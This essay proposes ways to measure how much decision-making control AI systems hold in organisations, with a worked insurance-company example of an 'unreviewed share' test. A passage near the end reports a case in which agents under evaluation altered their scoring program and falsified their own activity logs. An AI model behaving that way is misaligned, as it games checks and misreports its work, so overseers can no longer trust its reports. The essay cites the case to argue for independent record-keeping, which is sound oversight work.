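*Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares an AI agent with a person who holds a power of attorney. A power of attorney is written, names the person who receives control, limits that control and can be revoked. According to the paper, control handed to an agent today has none of these four features. That claim is too sweeping, since Kazakhstan's government can revoke SKAI's seat, but the four features are a useful checklist.

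The paper also cites a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, while only one in five had a process for retiring agents. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and the paper describes the figures as rough. Even if the true figure is half of 82 percent, many organisations would have no practical removal right over some of their agents, because they can't switch off a system they don't know about.

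### When dependence matters

AI already does a large share of the core work at some companies. According to The Decoder, Google says that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers review it. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote or helped write 80 percent of the company's code. A few years earlier, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code and documents on their laptops, as people did at any other technology company.

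These percentages show who produced the code but not who decided what it should do. A more relevant figure comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI could still have written most of the code, because an engineer can choose a change and correct the system's first attempt without typing much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but humans remained involved.

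The remaining 12 percent or so of changes apparently didn't need a person to steer or contribute. Many of those changes may have been trivial, so the figure doesn't show that AI controlled 12 percent of Google DeepMind's important decisions. The 88 percent could also exaggerate human influence, because "steer or contribute" could cover both an engineer who designed a change and one who fixed a line of it.

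An average for a whole company can also hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A company with similar results might depend heavily on AI to monitor training but hardly at all to write inference code, so it should measure dependence separately for each kind of work.

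Depending on a tool is different from being under its control. A hospital can't operate without electricity, but the current is the same whichever patients the surgeons treat. An AI system that ranks patients for surgery, however, favours some decisions over others. If the hospital also can't function without the system, the staff have a reason to accept rankings they would otherwise question.

Dependence should therefore count only when the system also has some influence over decisions. The Federal Reserve's limits on business relationships and the CMA's test work roughly this way. The time needed to replace a system is a better measure of dependence than its price, because a cheap system can be hard to replace.

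### What approval rates can show

If people often reject or correct a system's output, they are probably still making the decisions. Recent evidence comes from software companies, where a colleague normally reviews each change to the code. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard tracked 718 firms as they adopted coding agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that the firms then wrote about 30 percent more lines of code but did not finish significantly more tasks. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many corrections per proposed change, although the changes were no larger. Reviews also took 49 percent longer, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

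These reviewers were not approving everything without scrutiny. However, the study is observational, and some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would explain part of the increase. Asking for a correction is also a limited form of control, because a reviewer can fix a dozen errors in a new feature without considering whether the company should build it.

The same results show why human influence might shrink. One junior engineer told the researchers that a single senior colleague had to approve all changes on a project and could review the junior engineer's work only about once a week. A firm in that position gets little benefit from writing code faster unless it hires more reviewers or reviews less, and reviewing less is cheaper.

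A low rate of rejection is much harder to interpret. If staff approve 980 of 1,000 proposals from an AI system, the proposals may be excellent and carefully checked, or the staff may not be reading them at all.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests distinguishing careful staff from careless staff by slipping in deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they override. If each company adds 40 flawed proposals, the careful staff might override 36 and the careless staff 8. Samples this small give imprecise estimates. The careless staff's measured rate would be 20 percent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. The gap between the two companies is still large enough to tell them apart.

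The method has some practical problems. Staff who expect a test may be unusually careful for a while, and someone has to stop any flawed proposal that staff miss from going into effect. A company may also take only a handful of its biggest decisions each year, too few to hide 40 fakes among them.

More fundamentally, the method detects failures to notice mistakes, and a system can have great influence without making any. If a retailer could reasonably expand into either Spain or Poland and would pick whichever country its AI system recommended, there is no mistake to notice. To measure this influence, the company could compare the choices of managers who have seen the recommendation with those of managers who haven't. An employer could measure the influence of a hiring tool's score on recruiters in the same way.

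### Counting copies together

A company may run hundreds of copies of one AI model, each with its own instructions and a small part of the work. If 20 copies each make 1 percent of the company's important decisions, together they make a fifth of those decisions, even though no single copy looks significant.

According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), copies of an AI system with different instructions can have different goals, which is a reason to hesitate before adding the copies together. In the paper's example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, and it is hard to know whether the two would cooperate or compete.

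Shared behaviour matters more than shared goals when measuring influence. Two copies of a model working for rival departments may still rely on the same inaccurate source or miss the same kind of fraud, and a change to the underlying model can alter both at once. Suppose five copies check every payment, and each misses 10 percent of frauds. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss only one fraud in 100,000. If their mistakes are identical, all five miss one in ten, so the four extra checks catch no additional fraud.

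CFIUS counts investors together only if they have arranged to act together. This approach would work badly for copies of one AI model, which can behave alike without any arrangement. A sensible rule would presume that the copies count as one system unless the company can rebut this, for instance by showing that copies in its legal and sales departments make different mistakes on the same problems.

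The company would need to know which model each product uses. It might buy its hiring software and its accounting software from different firms and not realise that both run on the same model.

### Tiers for a system without shares

The Federal Reserve's tiers depend on an investor's percentage of the votes, but an AI system holds no shares. One alternative measure is the proportion of an organisation's consequential decisions that the system makes without independent human review. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) names scale and speed among the properties central to how AI systems affect control. These properties make counting decisions more suitable than counting board seats, because one system can process thousands of cases at once, while a director can attend only one meeting at a time.

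The organisation would first need a fixed list of consequential decisions. CFIUS's list of important matters, such as major contracts and budgets, is a good starting point. A review would count as independent if the reviewer had the authority and knowledge to decide otherwise and looked at relevant information that the system hadn't selected. California's conditions for human involvement are similar, but they don't require information from outside the system. A second copy of the same model would not count as an independent reviewer.

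Let n be the number of consequential decisions in a year. The system makes a of them with no human involved, and people approve another r of its proposals without an independent review. The unreviewed share is then:

u = (a + r) / n

If u is below 5 percent, the regulator presumes that the system does not have control. At 50 percent or more, it presumes control regardless of the other facts. Between those levels, it presumes control if the system reaches any one of the limits in the table, and the limits get stricter as u rises. The last column gives the figures for an invented insurance company.

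| Relationship | Limit if u is 5% to under 20% | Limit if u is 20% to under 50% | The insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior briefings it drafts that nobody checks against the originals | 75% or more | 50% or more | 60% |
| Core work it does, if replacing it would take over 30 days | 80% or more | 50% or more | 70%, with 60 days to replace it |
| Refusals that staff can't reverse within a working day | 50% or more | 25% or more | 10% |
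| Staff whose tasks or ratings it sets without a manager's review | 50% or more | 25% or more | 30% |
| Trial shutdown | Core services stop within a day | Core services stop within five days | Services ran for eight days |
| Decisions reserved for people that it made anyway | Any | Any | None |

The presumption would be rebuttable and would lead only to an independent examination of how the organisation makes decisions. The limits can therefore be fairly low, since a false alarm would take up some of the insurer's time and money but would not force it to give up the system.

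### One change at the insurer

Last year the insurer made 500 consequential decisions, including those on large claims, price changes and contracts with repair firms. The AI system made 30 of them alone. In another 45, a manager approved the system's proposal after reading only its summary. People independently reviewed the other 425. The unreviewed share is (30 + 45) / 500, or 15 percent, so the first column of limits applies. The insurer is below all of them, so there is no presumption of control.

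This year the managers are busy, and the summaries have been reliable. The only change is that the managers stop opening the files on 40 of the large claims and approve those from the summaries as well.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Decided with no human involved | 30 | 30 |
| Approved from the system's summary | 45 | 85 |
| Independently reviewed | 425 | 385 |
| Unreviewed share | 15% | 23% |
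| Limits reached | None | Briefings, core work and staff |

The insurer's software has not changed and still does the same share of the work, but the regulator would now presume that the system has control. A test of the software alone would have found nothing new this year. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues more generally that a system's influence in an organisation can grow without any change in its technical capabilities. It therefore treats competence, people's willingness to rely on an output, and authority separately.

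If the insurer arranged for another supplier to take over within 20 days, it would no longer reach the limit on core work, but it would still reach the other two. If it read the files on 16 more claims, the unreviewed share would fall to 99 out of 500, or 19.8 percent, and the presumption would no longer apply. That would restore some human judgement, but it would also put the insurer just below a threshold, where many investors stop buying shares.

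The insurer could more easily lower the unreviewed share by enlarging the denominator. If it added 76 routine decisions that people always make, the share would be 115 out of 576, which is also just under 20 percent. To prevent this, the regulator would have to fix the list of consequential decisions in advance. Even a fixed list would give a disputed claim the same weight as the closure of a regional office. The last row of limits partly corrects for that, because a single decision can trigger the presumption if the insurer had reserved it for people.

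The result also depends on what counts as a review. Suppose an inspector had found that in 25 of last year's 425 independent reviews, the manager had opened the file but not read it. The unreviewed share would have been 100 out of 500, exactly 20 percent, and the insurer would have reached the three limits a year earlier. An error of about 6 percent in classifying the reviews is enough to change the outcome, so the figures should be used only to decide who gets a closer look.

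### Whose influence it is

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that an AI system makes decisions only because an organisation chose to give it the job. On this view, the managers of an insurer that uses such a system remain in control and have merely chosen a convenient method of making decisions.

That description fits the insurer well if its managers can change the method. Accountants treat a fund manager as an agent when a single party can dismiss it at will, and an AI system that staff can correct, replace or switch off is in a similar position. The description becomes less convincing as the trial shutdowns get shorter and fewer managers remember how to assess a claim.

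The influence may also belong to the developer. The same work notes that an organisation that adopts AI rarely makes all the relevant choices itself, and that some effects of earlier choices appear only once the system is in use. Suppose an update makes the insurer's system refuse 5 percent more claims for water damage. If the developer intended this, it has changed the insurer's policy without a vote, a board seat or an instruction to its managers. Existing law is better suited to this case, since the developer is a company and the British test already covers influence through technology and supply.

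A deeper objection is that an AI system may have no aims of its own. Regulators worry about an investor's unused power because the investor might later want to use it, and that reason would not apply to a system without aims.

An AI system can have influence without having aims. A SCHUFA credit score has no aims, yet banks refused loans to nearly everyone whose score was poor. The word "control" is therefore misleading if it suggests that a system without aims is plotting. Anyone who can alter such a system's behaviour, including an attacker, can also use its unused power. The six measurements would come out the same whether or not an AI system has aims.

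It therefore makes sense to first measure how much the system determines, and then ask who can direct it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* similarly proposes a separate audit of who has authority over the design of agents. The second question may sometimes have no good answer. For example, the developer may be unable to predict what the system will recommend to a particular insurer, while the insurer's managers may be unable to judge the recommendations. Decisions would then follow the system's outputs without anybody directing them, so a test that looked only for a controlling person or company would find none. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar situation.

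### Who keeps the record

Nearly all the evidence for such a test would come from the organisation itself. This has worked badly under New York's hiring law, where employers decide for themselves whether their software matters enough for the law to apply.

Companies discuss the risk in public. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Salesforce's warning that its AI could send emails a sales manager had not reviewed or approved. A customer can't tell from the warning how often this happens. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) goes further and measures the company's use of its own agents, including how much it spends on them relative to staff and how researchers divide their time. Those figures mainly measure activity, so an outsider would still need to know which decisions the agents made.

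*Who Can Say No?* proposes a useful record of who acted on the model's output in each decision, who could have overruled it and what happened. The monitoring system would write the record, never the agent. The paper justifies this rule with a case from July 2026, in which agents under evaluation altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. If an insurer let its claims system count its own unreviewed decisions, the count could be falsely low.

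People can still make misleading entries in a separate log. For example, a manager may approve a claim in four seconds and tick a box confirming that she read the file. *The Authority Resolution Framework* would require business, technical and governance staff to confirm each score independently, because each group can spot a different kind of failure. This should catch honest mistakes but may miss deliberate misreporting, because all three groups work for the same employer. An outside inspector could do more by comparing the log with emails and meeting notes, as the CMA did with Microsoft and OpenAI, or by watching a trial shutdown.

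The direction of the bias would depend on the consequences of a finding. At present, companies often gain from making their AI sound powerful, and IHC has publicised Aiden Insight's strategic work in several press releases. If the same work could lead to an investigation, a company in IHC's position would have a reason to call it routine data analysis.
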